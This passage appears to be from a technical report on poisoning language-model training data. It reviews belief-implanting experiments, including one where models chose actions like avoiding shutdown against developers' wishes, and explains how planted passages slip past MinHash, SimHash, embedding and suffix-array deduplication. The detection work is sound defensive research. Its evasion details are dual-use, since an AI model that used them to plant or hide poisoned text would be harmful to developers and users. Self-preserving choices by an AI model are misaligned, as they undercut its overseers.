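In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to finished models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

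They then graded the answers in two ways. Suppose the question is whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. A model that replies only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C gets credit under lenient grading, because it has recited the fact. Under strict grading, it has to conclude that the container would melt. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. With more repetition, the models still recited the fact well but did not get consistently better at using it.

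O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model 20 facts one after another, then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of questions about them correctly when the facts were taught with repeated statements, and 46% when they were taught with varied examples. A follow-up experiment found that how well a fact survived depended on how the later facts were taught, while the wording of the fact itself had no clear effect. Ordinary web text is varied, so the 1% result may have little relevance to a planted passage.

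A model can also retain traces of a repeated statement after it stops using the statement. O'Neill and colleagues looked at cases in which a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact. In the median case, the statement itself kept 69% of the probability it had gained from training. A tester who measures loss could therefore detect the passage in a model that no longer acts on it.

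These experiments fine-tuned models on single facts. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used longer texts and a setup closer to pretraining. They mixed 36 research papers, court opinions and medical reports, all too recent for the models to have seen, into general web text. Some models trained repeatedly on the original documents, some on the originals and nine paraphrases, and others only on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same content. Every version of the training data had the same number of tokens about the documents.

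In the setup closest to real pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters gave these results:

| Training text | Multiple choice, stated facts | Multiple choice, inferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Blogs, textbooks and questions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Repetition helped a little with stated facts and hardly at all with inferences. Paraphrasing added almost nothing, so the benefit of varied material came from presenting the content in different ways, not just from rewording it. Repetition did have one advantage when the models completed sentences based closely on the original documents. The model trained on the originals gave the right words a higher probability than the one trained only on the rewritten material. The benefit of varied material was small in a model with 1 billion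 parameters and grew with model size, so experiments on small models may understate it.

### How many documents it takes to implant a belief

The information in the papers and court opinions did not conflict with the models' earlier training. False claims are harder to teach. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 false claims on a 70-billion-parameter model using *synthetic document finetuning*, in which researchers generate thousands of documents that treat a claim as true and then finetune a trained model on them. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

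The false claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. The least plausible ones needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) still uses 10,000 documents for each fact in its main experiments.

Slocum and colleagues then kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased a single description. Variety made little difference when the model answered direct questions about the claim. Varied documents worked much better for tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing software for an oven. A model trained on a repeated passage may therefore give the planted answer when asked directly, but fail to apply it elsewhere.

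They also tried repeating fewer documents more often, with the same amount of training. For the more plausible claims, a much smaller set worked about as well as the full set. For one very implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%. Even 2,000 different documents are far more varied than a single paragraph, so these results give only limited evidence that repeating one passage is enough.

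Large amounts of varied text don't always work, either. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, about 1% of which came from generated documents about AI systems. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly in one model's training data and well in another's. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of which served the assistant's interests against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown.

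The stories of bad behaviour raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%. This took an average of about 2,780 documents for each test question, and the share did not change on questions without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on these stories made fewer bad choices than one trained without the extra documents. The stories of good behaviour had a far larger effect, lowering the share from 45% to 9%. They worked just as well on questions without matching documents and still made a large difference after post-training. The two sets were about the same size, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. An estimate of how many documents it takes to change a model's behaviour with one message is therefore unlikely to hold for another.

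### What this means for the 250 pages

The table compares the 250-page example with the smallest amounts of planted text in the pretraining experiments above.

| Case | Planted texts | Planted tokens | Per 100 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250-page example | 250 | 32,500 | 3 |
| Graf and colleagues, 65 million parameters | 520 | 26,000 | 1,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | 10,400 | 520,000 | 1,000 |
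| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 160 |

If a passage's share of the corpus determines its effect, the planted paragraph is harmless. Its share is about 300 times smaller than the lowest that Graf and colleagues tested, which moved their smallest model by only 3 points.

If the number of copies determines the effect, the expected shift from 250 copies of the paragraph depends on whether we count copies of one text or all statements of the same claim. Each text in the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training data appeared about 260 times, and that base model shifted by 11.2 points. But 39 other texts promoted the same brand, so the model trained on the claim about 10,400 times. By total statements of the claim, the closest match is the smallest model, which trained on 520 statements and shifted by 3.0 points. The 250 copies of the paragraph provide about half as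 many statements, though each is more than twice as long.

None of these experiments planted a single fixed paragraph in otherwise original pages, so any answer is partly a guess. Training on 250 copies would probably leave a model with a clear memory of the wording, and might shift a base model's answers to questions phrased much like the passage. It probably wouldn't change answers about a subject that the rest of the corpus covers well, and instruction tuning would probably remove much of any effect. The risk is greater for an obscure subject, such as a new product or a little-known person, because the planted passage might be most of the training text about it. Someone who finds a repeated passage should therefore check how many other documents in the corpus discuss the same subject.

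The brand texts also suggest using a lower minimum length for the search. They average about 50 tokens, so many would fall just short of the 50-token minimum that seemed reasonable for memory of wording. The effect came from 40 texts together, and a single one might have had very little effect. But a planter can use several passages at once, so a search for planted claims should start at around 30 tokens.

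No minimum will help against someone who plants thousands of different documents, as Slocum and colleagues did. Those documents may share no passage, so finding them requires searching for repeated claims instead of repeated text.

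## Why comparing whole documents misses the passage

Removing exact copies of documents doesn't remove a paragraph that appears on 250 pages when no two of those pages are identical. The usual next step is MinHash with banding, which looks for documents that are mostly the same. *LSHBloom* (2024), which proposes a version that needs less memory, lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash on their training data. With typical settings, MinHash with banding has almost no chance of matching any two of the 250 pages.

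### How MinHash with banding works

1. Break each document into shingles and treat the document as the set of those shingles. Lee and colleagues, who found the wedding advice in C4, use runs of five words.
2. Run every shingle through a hash function and keep only the smallest value.
3. Repeat this with many different hash functions. The resulting list of smallest values is the document's *signature*.
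4. Cut the signature into *bands* of equal length. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every value in at least one band.
5. Check the candidates with a more exact measure, group the ones that pass, and keep one document from each group.

Keeping the smallest value works because the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. The two sentences about the bridge, one with Friday and one with Monday, have six distinct shingles between them and share four. A hash function in effect puts the six in random order. The sentences have the same smallest value if a shared shingle comes first, and different values otherwise. The chance of agreement is therefore 4 in 6, which is also their Jaccard similarity. The share of positions at which two documents' signatures agree is thus an estimate of their similarity.

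A program can then look up which documents have the same band instead of comparing every pair. If two documents have similarity s, they agree on all b values in a given band with probability s^b. With r bands, the chance that they agree on at least one whole band is

1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

Papers differ in their notation. *PUFFER* (2026), which describes this as the standard method, uses B for the number of bands and R for the number of values in each. It is worth checking what the letters mean before copying a paper's settings.

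Lee and colleagues use 450 bands of 20 values, or 9,000 values per document. Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.5% chance of becoming candidates. At 0.7 the chance falls to 30%, and at 0.5 to 0.04%. For each candidate pair, they calculate the actual Jaccard similarity and then the *edit similarity*, which depends on how many tokens must change to turn one text into the other. Both must exceed 0.8.

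Comparing whole documents works well for finding near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues found that 3.04% of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates, including one group of 250,933. Many near-duplicates were computer-generated pages that differed only in names, places, products or dates.

### The chance of matching two host pages

Each of the 250 pages has 1,000 words and therefore 996 five-word shingles. The planted paragraph has 100 words and contributes 96 of them. Runs that cross the edge of the paragraph include words from the text around it, so they differ from page to page. If the pages have nothing else in common, their similarity is

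s = 96 / (996 + 996 − 96) = 96 / 1,896 ≈ 0.05.

With the settings from Lee and colleagues, the chance that two such pages become candidates is about 450 × s^20, or 5.5 in 10²⁴. The 250 pages form 31,125 pairs, but the chance that at least one becomes a candidate is still below 2 in 10¹⁹.

Other developers use fewer hash values. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training corpora, found 9,000 values too expensive. Its developers chose 93 bands of 15 to give a similar curve, and used 14 bands of 9 to look for leftover duplicates in published corpora. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), a corpus of Nordic languages, used only 2 bands of 5. The formula gives these chances of a match:

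| Settings | Two host pages (s ≈ 0.05) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, 450 bands of 20 | 5.5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% |
| *DataComp-LM*, 93 bands of 15 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.3% | 36% | 96% |
| *DataComp-LM*, 14 bands of 9 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7% | 44% | 87% |
| *The Nordic Pile*, 2 bands of 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6% | 31% | 55% |

Even the settings in the last row would have only about a 2% chance of producing any candidates among the 250 pages. Any candidates would then fail the next check, because *The Nordic Pile* required an actual Jaccard similarity of 0.5.

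### How much of each page the passage must fill

The same arithmetic shows how large a passage would have to be. Suppose two pages have n shingles each, and the passage accounts for a share p of them. The pages share pn shingles and have 2n − pn distinct ones in total, so

J = p / (2 − p), which gives p = 2J / (1 + J).

For a threshold of J = 0.7, p is 1.4 / 1.7, or 82%. For thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, it is 67% and 89%. Two pages that share a 100-word paragraph would reach a similarity of 0.7 only if each had at most 20 other words, and 0.8 only if each had at most 12. If one page is longer than the other, the similarity is lower still. A page that contains only the paragraph has a similarity of just 0.096 with a 1,000-word host page.

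*DataComp-LM* reports how much repeated text remains after whole-document comparison. Comparing documents with MinHash cut a pool of 76 billion tokens to 62 billion. Also removing repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens left 48 billion. More than a fifth of the text that remained after MinHash was therefore in repeated stretches, although most of that was probably boilerplate.

### Why a looser filter fails

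An obvious response is to make the bands shorter, so that less similar documents match. If Lee and colleagues' 450 bands held 2 values each instead of 20, two host pages would match with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0506²)^450 ≈ 0.68.

That would be enough to link nearly all of the 250 pages into one group, but too many other pages would also match. Two pages with a similarity of 0.01 would have a 4.4% chance of becoming candidates. A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so if every pair were that similar, about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs would become candidates.

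That figure is pessimistic, because two 1,000-word pages must share about 20 five-word runs to reach a similarity of 0.01, and most unrelated pages share far fewer. But pages can easily share that many through a menu or a cookie notice. Even if only one pair in a million had a similarity of 0.01, the filter would return about 22 billion of them, compared with about 21,000 pairs of host pages. At a similarity of 0.001, or about two shared runs, the chance of a match is only 0.045%, but if every pair were that similar, the filter would return more than 10¹⁴ candidates.

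Longer bands would exclude more of these pairs, but many more bands would be needed to keep catching the host pages. With 5 values per band, catching 68% of the host pairs would take about 3.5 million bands, or 17 million hash values for a page with only 996 shingles. Storing the shingles themselves would take far less space.

The later checks would have to change too. A host pair with a similarity of 0.05 fails a threshold of 0.8, however it became a candidate. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would match the host pages, but also any two pages of the same length that share a 100-word licence notice. Lee and colleagues also group documents that are connected by a chain of matches, even when those at either end have nothing in common. At such a low threshold, a large share of web pages could end up in one group, and keeping one document from each group would delete all but one of them.

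Jaccard similarity measures how much of two pages is the same, and two host pages are about 95% different by this measure. A more accurate estimate would still show them as different. Running MinHash on passages instead of documents avoids this problem because the surrounding text no longer counts.

### SimHash and long documents

SimHash also compresses a whole document, but into a single string of bits. It turns each shingle into a string of ones and zeros, then keeps the more common value at each position across the document's shingles. Documents that share most of their shingles have hashes that differ in only a few bits.

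Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, used SimHash to find near-duplicates in the web portion of ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 59 languages. They used shingles of length six and counted documents as near-duplicates if their hashes were within four bits of each other. This flagged about 0.7% of documents on average, but some of the long ones were false positives. They explain that SimHash largely ignores the order of the text, so long documents are more likely to look alike.

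They therefore kept documents longer than 6,000 characters even when SimHash flagged them, and searched those documents for long shared substrings instead. They found that an average of 21.67% of the data was duplicated.

SimHash would also miss the planted paragraph. In a 64-bit hash, two unrelated documents differ in 32 bits on average. Two host pages would differ in about 30, far above the limit of four. Because the pages are about 6,000 characters long, a pipeline like the one for ROOTS would search the longer ones for shared substrings and check the slightly shorter ones only with SimHash.

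### Resemblance and containment

Andrei Broder's 1997 paper *On the Resemblance and Containment of Documents*, which Lee and colleagues cite for MinHash, distinguishes containment from *resemblance*, which is another name for Jaccard similarity. For shingle sets A and B,

resemblance of A and B = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|,

where A ∩ B is the set of shingles they share, A ∪ B is the set of shingles in either, and the bars mean the number of shingles in a set. Resemblance is the same in both directions, while containment can change when the texts swap places:

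| First text | Second text | Resemblance | Containment of first in second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted paragraph | Host page | 0.096 | 1 |
| Host page | Planted paragraph | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Host page | Another host page | 0.051 | 0.096 |

The planted paragraph's containment in a host page is 1, however long the page is. Reflection's check for leaked test questions relies on this, but its engineers had each question as a separate text. Someone who doesn't know the planted paragraph can only compare one page with another, and the containment between two host pages is 0.096. That is almost twice their resemblance, but any two pages of this length that shared 96 shingles of boilerplate would score the same.

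The one exception is when the planter also published the paragraph on a page of its own. That page's containment in each of the 250 host pages would be nearly 1, so a search that calculated containment between documents could find the paragraph without anyone knowing its wording.

*DataComp-LM* describes a test that resembles containment but compares each document with the rest of the corpus. A program reads the documents in turn, records every 13-token run, and removes a document if more than 80% of its runs have already appeared. On a host page whose other text is new, only about 10% of the runs have appeared before, so the page stays. The program also tests each paragraph separately, which could catch a planted paragraph that the document test misses.

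### One embedding for a whole page

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so developers can use embeddings to find documents with the same meaning but different wording. *DataComp-LM* mentions one such method, SemDeDup, which groups documents by their embeddings and removes those that are too close to others in their group.

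Comparing embeddings doesn't depend on exact wording, but one embedding for a whole page can dilute a short passage even more than Jaccard similarity does. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have nothing in common. As a toy model, suppose a page's embedding is the weighted average of a list u for the planted paragraph and another list for the rest of the page. All the lists have length 1, and the paragraph makes up 10% of each page:

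page A = 0.1u + 0.9a,

page B = 0.1u + 0.9b.

If u, a and b have nothing in common, the cosine similarity of the two pages is

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 0.012.

Two otherwise unrelated pages would have a similarity of 0 without the shared paragraph. If the rest of the two pages had a similarity of 0.3, adding the paragraph would raise it only to 0.309. The ordinary variation between pages would hide a change that small. For two otherwise unrelated pages to reach a similarity of 0.9, the paragraph would have to fill three quarters of each.

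Real embedding models don't simply average the parts of a page, so a striking paragraph might count for more than its length suggests. Many models also read only a limited number of tokens, so they might not read the paragraph at all if the page is long. The calculation gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't replace testing a particular model on pages that contain a known passage.

### Planted comments in a real pipeline

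Graf and colleagues, whose brand experiment tested the effect of planted text, also estimated how much planted text would get through data cleaning. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. Each page becomes a host document, so the attacker doesn't have to write the original text.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the text extractor and filters used for Olmo 3's data.

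| Stage | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages, and all five together let through 0.13%. Graf and colleagues' document-level deduplication filter had no effect on survival. This makes sense because two otherwise unrelated 1,000-word pages that share a comment of about 37 words would have a similarity of less than 0.02.

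The planted comments did not make pages much more likely to fail the filters. With the original comments left in place, 7.2% of pages passed, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference between the two sets of pages significant. The filters score whole documents, so whether a page passes depends mostly on the rest of its text.

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 host documents into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who chose only pages with comments would need about 6,300. One who writes the host pages can run the published filters on them first and may need far fewer.

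How a passage is planted affects whether it reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements did not, because Common Crawl saves pages before the scripts that load the advertisements have run. They also had a language model rewrite web text, as a developer might before training, and about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. Rewriting could also give each copy different wording, making the claims harder to find by searching for repeated text.

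These figures come from one openly published pipeline, and others may filter more or less strictly. Graf and colleagues tested automated posting on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample. But real sites may have moderators or bot protection that don't show up in a saved page, so the 3.4% may be too high.

The deduplication result needs particular care because a sample of this size contains few of the repeated copies found in a full crawl. In a full crawl, deduplication could even favor the planted text. According to the *Olmo 3* report, the model's developers kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-duplicates. If a 1,000-word page later gains a 37-word comment, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.96. MinHash would group them, and the pipeline would discard the earlier, clean version.

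## Finding identical stretches of text with suffix arrays

Two of the 250 host pages share 100 consecutive words but otherwise look unrelated. A suffix array can find that shared passage wherever it starts on each page, even if the searcher doesn't know its wording. Lee and colleagues used this method to find the wedding advice in C4.

### A suffix array built by hand

A *suffix* is the text from some position to the end. Take a corpus of two short documents, with the words numbered in order:

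- Document A: try (1) Velda (2) tea (3) because (4) Velda (5) tea (6) helps (7)
- Document B: maybe (8) Velda (9) tea (10) helps (11) sleep (12)

Each of the twelve words begins a suffix, which here stops at the end of its document. Sorting the suffixes alphabetically gives this table:

| Row | Position | Document | Suffix | Opening words shared with row above | Word before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
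| 1 | 4 | A | because Velda tea helps | – | tea |
| 2 | 7 | A | helps | 0 | tea |
| 3 | 11 | B | helps sleep | 1 | tea |
| 4 | 8 | B | maybe Velda tea helps sleep | 0 | (start) |
| 5 | 12 | B | sleep | 0 | helps |
| 6 | 3 | A | tea because Velda tea helps | 0 | Velda |
| 7 | 6 | A | tea helps | 1 | Velda |
| 8 | 10 | B | tea helps sleep | 2 | Velda |
| 9 | 1 | A | try Velda tea because Velda tea helps | 0 | (start) |
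| 10 | 2 | A | Velda tea because Velda tea helps | 0 | try |
| 11 | 5 | A | Velda tea helps | 2 | because |
| 12 | 9 | B | Velda tea helps sleep | 3 | maybe |

The suffix array is just the list of positions: 4, 7, 11, 8, 12, 3, 6, 10, 1, 2, 5, 9. A program that needs the words looks them up in the corpus.

Sorting puts repeats next to each other, because any suffix that falls between two suffixes starting with "Velda tea" must start with "Velda tea" too. The program therefore compares each row only with the one above it, which takes 11 comparisons here instead of 66 for all pairs. To find repeats of at least three words, it reads down the table and stops at row 12, where "Velda tea helps" matches the row above.

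The end of a repeat also appears as a shorter repeat, such as "tea helps" in rows 7 and 8. The last column shows that "Velda" comes before both copies, so the match extends further to the left. "Velda tea helps" follows "because" in one document and "maybe" in the other, so it can't be extended any further left. In a real corpus, the 130-token planted paragraph would produce matches of at least 50 tokens from 81 starting positions on each page. A program merges these overlapping matches into one span.

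Sorting billions of suffixes word by word would be slow where the text contains long repeats. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) describes a faster method called *prefix doubling*. The program sorts the suffixes by their first word, then by their first two words, then four, and so on, using the ranks from each round to do the next. In the example, positions 2, 5 and 9 are tied after the first round because they all start with "Velda". They stay tied after the second round because the next word is "tea" each time. In the third round, the program compares the ranks of the suffixes that start two words later, at positions 4, 7 and 11. The second round put these in the order "because Velda", "helps" and "helps sleep", so positions 2, 5 and 9 go in the same order. Even a repeat of 130 tokens needs at most eight rounds of doubling.

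### Counting the documents behind a repeat

"Velda tea" fills rows 10 to 12, so it occurs three times, but in only two documents. The two counts can rank passages differently. If a single page repeats its own slogan 300 times and a planted passage appears once on each of 250 pages, counting occurrences ranks the slogan first, while counting documents ranks the planted passage first, with a score of 250 against 1.

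To count documents, a program takes each block of neighbouring rows that share enough opening text, uses a list of where the documents start to look up which document each row comes from, and counts each document once. It also has to stop every match at the end of a document, or the end of one document and the beginning of the next could combine into a false repeat.

A corpus of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 stretches of text, which for a trillion tokens is about 5 × 10²³, far too many to count one by one. But many stretches fill the same rows of the suffix array. "Velda" and "Velda tea" both fill rows 10 to 12, so they occur the same number of times and in the same number of documents. In an array with n rows, the stretches that occur more than once fill at most n − 1 distinct blocks of rows. In a 2001 paper that Lee and colleagues cite, Mikio Yamamoto and Kenneth Church group substrings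 this way to obtain both counts for all of them.

In the suffix array for the trillion-token corpus, the suffixes that start at the first word of the planted paragraph form a block of 250 adjacent rows. They share at least their first 130 tokens, and each comes from a different document.

### Why paragraph and sentence boundaries don't matter

A suffix array has an entry for every position in the text, so it can find repeats that begin and end in the middle of a sentence. It still finds a planted paragraph that has an original sentence added in front, which a comparison of whole paragraphs would miss, because the entry for the first planted word sits next to the entries for the same passage on other pages.

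The wording has to be identical. If someone changes one token in the middle of the 130-token paragraph, two matching runs of about 64 tokens remain. Changing two evenly spaced tokens leaves three runs of about 43, and a search with a 50-token minimum finds none of them.

Accidental differences can also break a match. Text extraction might leave a line break on one page where another has a space, or one site might use curly quotation marks and another straight ones. Standardising spaces, capitals and punctuation before building the array can prevent many of these mismatches.

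### Where the 50-token minimum comes from

Unrelated documents share plenty of short phrases, so a search needs a minimum length. Lee and colleagues chose theirs by measuring how often stretches of each length repeat. For a length of k tokens, they calculated

m(k) = the probability that a k-token stretch starting at a random position also occurs somewhere else in the dataset.

They plotted this for C4 and three smaller datasets: news articles, Wikipedia pages and single sentences of news commentary. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, and the curve bends at about 10, probably because people often write the same few words independently, while longer matches mostly come from copying.

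They then read some 25-token matches and found no false positives, though they don't say how many they read. They doubled the length to 50 tokens to leave a very large margin for error.

That margin suits a developer who wants to delete text automatically without damaging original writing. Even with a 50-token minimum, the method flagged 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% in the news articles. But someone looking for planted text would miss every passage of 25 to 49 tokens, no matter how many copies there are.

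In the dataset of single sentences, about 90% of documents were shorter than 50 tokens, so the search couldn't match them even if they were identical. It removed about an eighth as much text there as comparing whole documents with MinHash did. On the three datasets with longer documents, Lee and colleagues found that the substring search generally removed more than MinHash did.

The brand experiment pointed to a minimum of around 30 tokens instead, and the check at 25 suggests that this would still produce few coincidental matches. The evidence comes from datasets no larger than C4, and coincidental matches are more likely in a bigger corpus. Requiring a match in at least 16 documents offsets some of that risk, because 16 people are much less likely than two to write the same 30 tokens independently. This requirement doesn't exclude harmless copying, such as a 30-token licence notice, and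 a lower minimum will return more matches of this kind.

### What a 500-byte minimum leaves out

*Olmo 3* used a much higher minimum of 500 bytes, or about 500 characters, when searching each shard for repeated sequences.

They also removed the original text between repeated sequences when the span began and ended with repeats and the repeats covered at least 80% of it. For example, two repeated sequences of 600 bytes with 200 original bytes between them cover 86% of the span, so the program removes the original bytes too. With 400 original bytes between them, the coverage is 75% and the original text stays.

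This rule allows for small edits in long passages. If a planter changes one word in the middle of a 1,200-byte passage, the text on each side is still long enough to match, and the changed word is removed along with it. The rule doesn't help with the 100-word paragraph, which is about 600 bytes long. A change to any character from the 101st to the 500th leaves no matching run of 500 bytes, so the search finds nothing.

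The search misses shorter paragraphs even when they are unedited. At about six characters per word, including the space, an 80-word paragraph is 480 bytes, and the wedding advice is only about 350. A search with Olmo 3's settings would therefore miss the advice, despite its 61,036 copies in C4, unless some of the text around it also matched.

These settings make sense for the stated purpose of removing boilerplate and leftover page code such as headers and footers. With such settings, a developer can run a suffix-array search over the whole web portion of a corpus and still not look for passages of the length a planter might use.

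*Olmo 3* is inconsistent about two details. The main text describes using 57 shards and keeping at least one occurrence of each repeated sequence, while the appendix describes using 56 shards and removing every occurrence. The number of shards matters little, but keeping one copy rather than none greatly affects how much planted text survives.

### When the copies are in different shards

Wang and colleagues calculated how many of a passage's C copies remain when a developer searches each of N shards separately. If a shard contains two or more copies, the program removes all of them. If it contains only one, the program leaves it because there is nothing to match it with.

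Take any one copy. Each of the other copies has a probability of 1 − 1/N of being in a different shard. For the copy to survive, all C − 1 of them must be, so the expected share that survives is

(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1).

If 250 copies are spread randomly across 56 shards, the chance that a given copy has no match in its own shard is (55/56)^249, or about 1%. With 20 copies, the chance is (55/56)^19, or about 71%. Searching each shard separately therefore removes nearly all of the 250 copies but leaves about 14 of the 20.

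If the program keeps one copy in each shard where it finds any, as the main text of *Olmo 3* may imply, the number that survives is the number of shards containing at least one copy. On average this is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^C].

The two rules give very different results for 56 shards:

| Copies planted | Copies left if all matches go | Copies left if one per shard stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 12 | 14 |
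| 20 | 14 | 17 |
| 56 | 21 | 36 |
| 100 | 17 | 47 |
| 250 | 3 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 56 |

If deduplication removes every matching copy within a shard, planting too many copies can reduce the number left. That number peaks at about 21 on average, when there are as many planted copies as shards. Planting 25 to 105 copies leaves at least 16 on average, the number that left a clear trace in Hubble's larger corpus. If deduplication keeps one copy per shard, planting more copies never reduces the number left, and with enough copies nearly every shard ends up with one.

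The formulas assume that each copy is in a different document, that the copies are identical and long enough to match, and that each document is assigned to a shard at random, independently of the others. A developer who groups pages by website or crawl date breaks the last assumption. If all the host pages are on one site and that site goes to one shard, the search compares every copy. But if someone plants one copy in each of 56 crawls and each crawl has its own shard, all 56 copies survive. Wang and colleagues note that their formula may not hold when documents aren't assigned at random.

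Comparing text within only part of a collection can miss much of the repetition. *CCNet* (2019), a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl data, divided one crawl into 1,600 shards and removed repeated paragraphs. 42% of a shard's characters remained when its paragraphs were compared only with each other, and 28% remained when the comparison covered 100 shards. The wider comparison therefore removed a third of the text that the narrower one had kept. CCNet matched hashes of paragraphs instead of using suffix arrays, but a suffix array built from part of a collection also misses copies in the rest.

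### Finding a passage despite the shards

Splitting a corpus into shards hinders removal more than detection. A search can find a passage if any one shard contains at least two copies. If 20 copies are spread randomly across 56 shards, the chance of this is 98%, and with 16 copies it is 91%. However, a program that removes matches would leave most of the 20 copies in place.

The 250 copies average fewer than five per shard, so applying a 16-document minimum to each shard separately would almost certainly discard the passage everywhere. The searcher should instead record every repeat that occurs at least twice in a shard, then count its copies across the whole corpus. This produces a long list of candidates, most of them boilerplate.

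Building one array for the whole corpus avoids the problem. Lee and colleagues sorted parts of C4 separately, then merged the results into a single array. Khan divides the suffixes by their opening words instead of by document. All suffixes that start with "Velda tea" go to the same part, whichever documents they come from, so all copies are compared and the parts don't have to be merged.

With this method, Khan built a single array for the Pile, a public corpus of 238 billion tokens, on one server in 37 minutes. Memory would limit the same server to about 420 billion tokens, so the trillion-token example would need a larger machine or a different method.

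### Looking up a suspected passage

Once a searcher has a candidate passage, a search engine like the one in *Infini-gram mini* can count its copies. The engine uses an *FM-index*, a compressed index related to the suffix array that is smaller than the original text.

The main part of an FM-index is the last column of the table above, which lists the word before each suffix in sorted order. Computer scientists call this column the *Burrows–Wheeler transform*. Together with a count of how many suffixes start with each word, it is enough to find any phrase by working backwards from its last word. For "Velda tea helps", the search goes as follows:

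1. Two suffixes start with "helps", in rows 2 and 3.
2. The word before is "tea" in both rows. These are the second and third times that "tea" appears in the column, so they lead to the second and third rows that start with "tea", which are rows 7 and 8.
3. The word before is now "Velda" in both rows. Again these are its second and third appearances in the column, so they lead to the second and third rows that start with "Velda", rows 11 and 12.

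Two rows remain, so the phrase occurs twice. Stepping from one row to another works because the occurrences of a word in the column are in the same order as the rows that start with that word. Both are sorted by the text that follows the word.

*Infini-gram mini* works with bytes instead of words. To save space, it stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. If a match falls on an entry it hasn't stored, the program steps backwards through the text until it reaches a stored one, then adds the number of steps to that entry's position to locate the match. A separate list of where each document starts identifies the document containing the match, and the index can rebuild that document's text.

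The basic search counts occurrences. To count documents, a searcher has to locate each match and count each matching document once. If the corpus is split into shards, the program searches each shard for the same known string and adds up the results. It searches one 16.7-terabyte corpus this way in 25 shards. When a pair of copies turns up in one shard, searching for their shared text can therefore find all the identical copies in the others.

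The lookup requires an exact match, including capital letters, so a search for the whole paragraph misses a copy with even one altered word. Searching for short excerpts can still find such a copy. To detect leaked test questions, *Infini-gram mini* took a 50-character excerpt starting at each word of a question and checked what share of the excerpts occurred anywhere in the corpus. It labelled a question "dirty" if at least 80% did and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% did. The planted paragraph would give about 90 excerpts, and changing one word would prevent only about nine of them from matching.

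A high share doesn't prove that the excerpts come from the same document, so the searcher still has to retrieve and read the pages. Matches for very short texts are especially unreliable. One test question, "Where do you buy vegetables?", matched a line in an unrelated conversation.

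## Counting repeated paragraphs, sentences and word runs by hashing

A suffix array finds a repeat wherever it starts, but building one for a whole web corpus takes a very large machine. Hashing is easier to spread over many ordinary machines. A program cuts every document into pieces, hashes each piece and counts how often each hash occurs in the corpus. The weakness is that two copies of a passage match only if the program cuts them in the same places.

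### Split, normalise, hash and count

Wang and colleagues used this approach on a corpus of 6.28 trillion tokens. Their program detects repeats in four steps:

1. **Split.** It cuts each document at paragraph breaks, line breaks and the punctuation that ends sentences. Reading from left to right, it joins any piece shorter than 32 characters to the pieces after it until the total reaches 32. This keeps headings and list markers from becoming units of their own. A short piece at the very end of a document stays as it is.
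2. **Normalise.** It replaces dates, prices and other figures with placeholders, so that "12 people found this review helpful" and "57 people found this review helpful" become identical. It leaves computer code unchanged.
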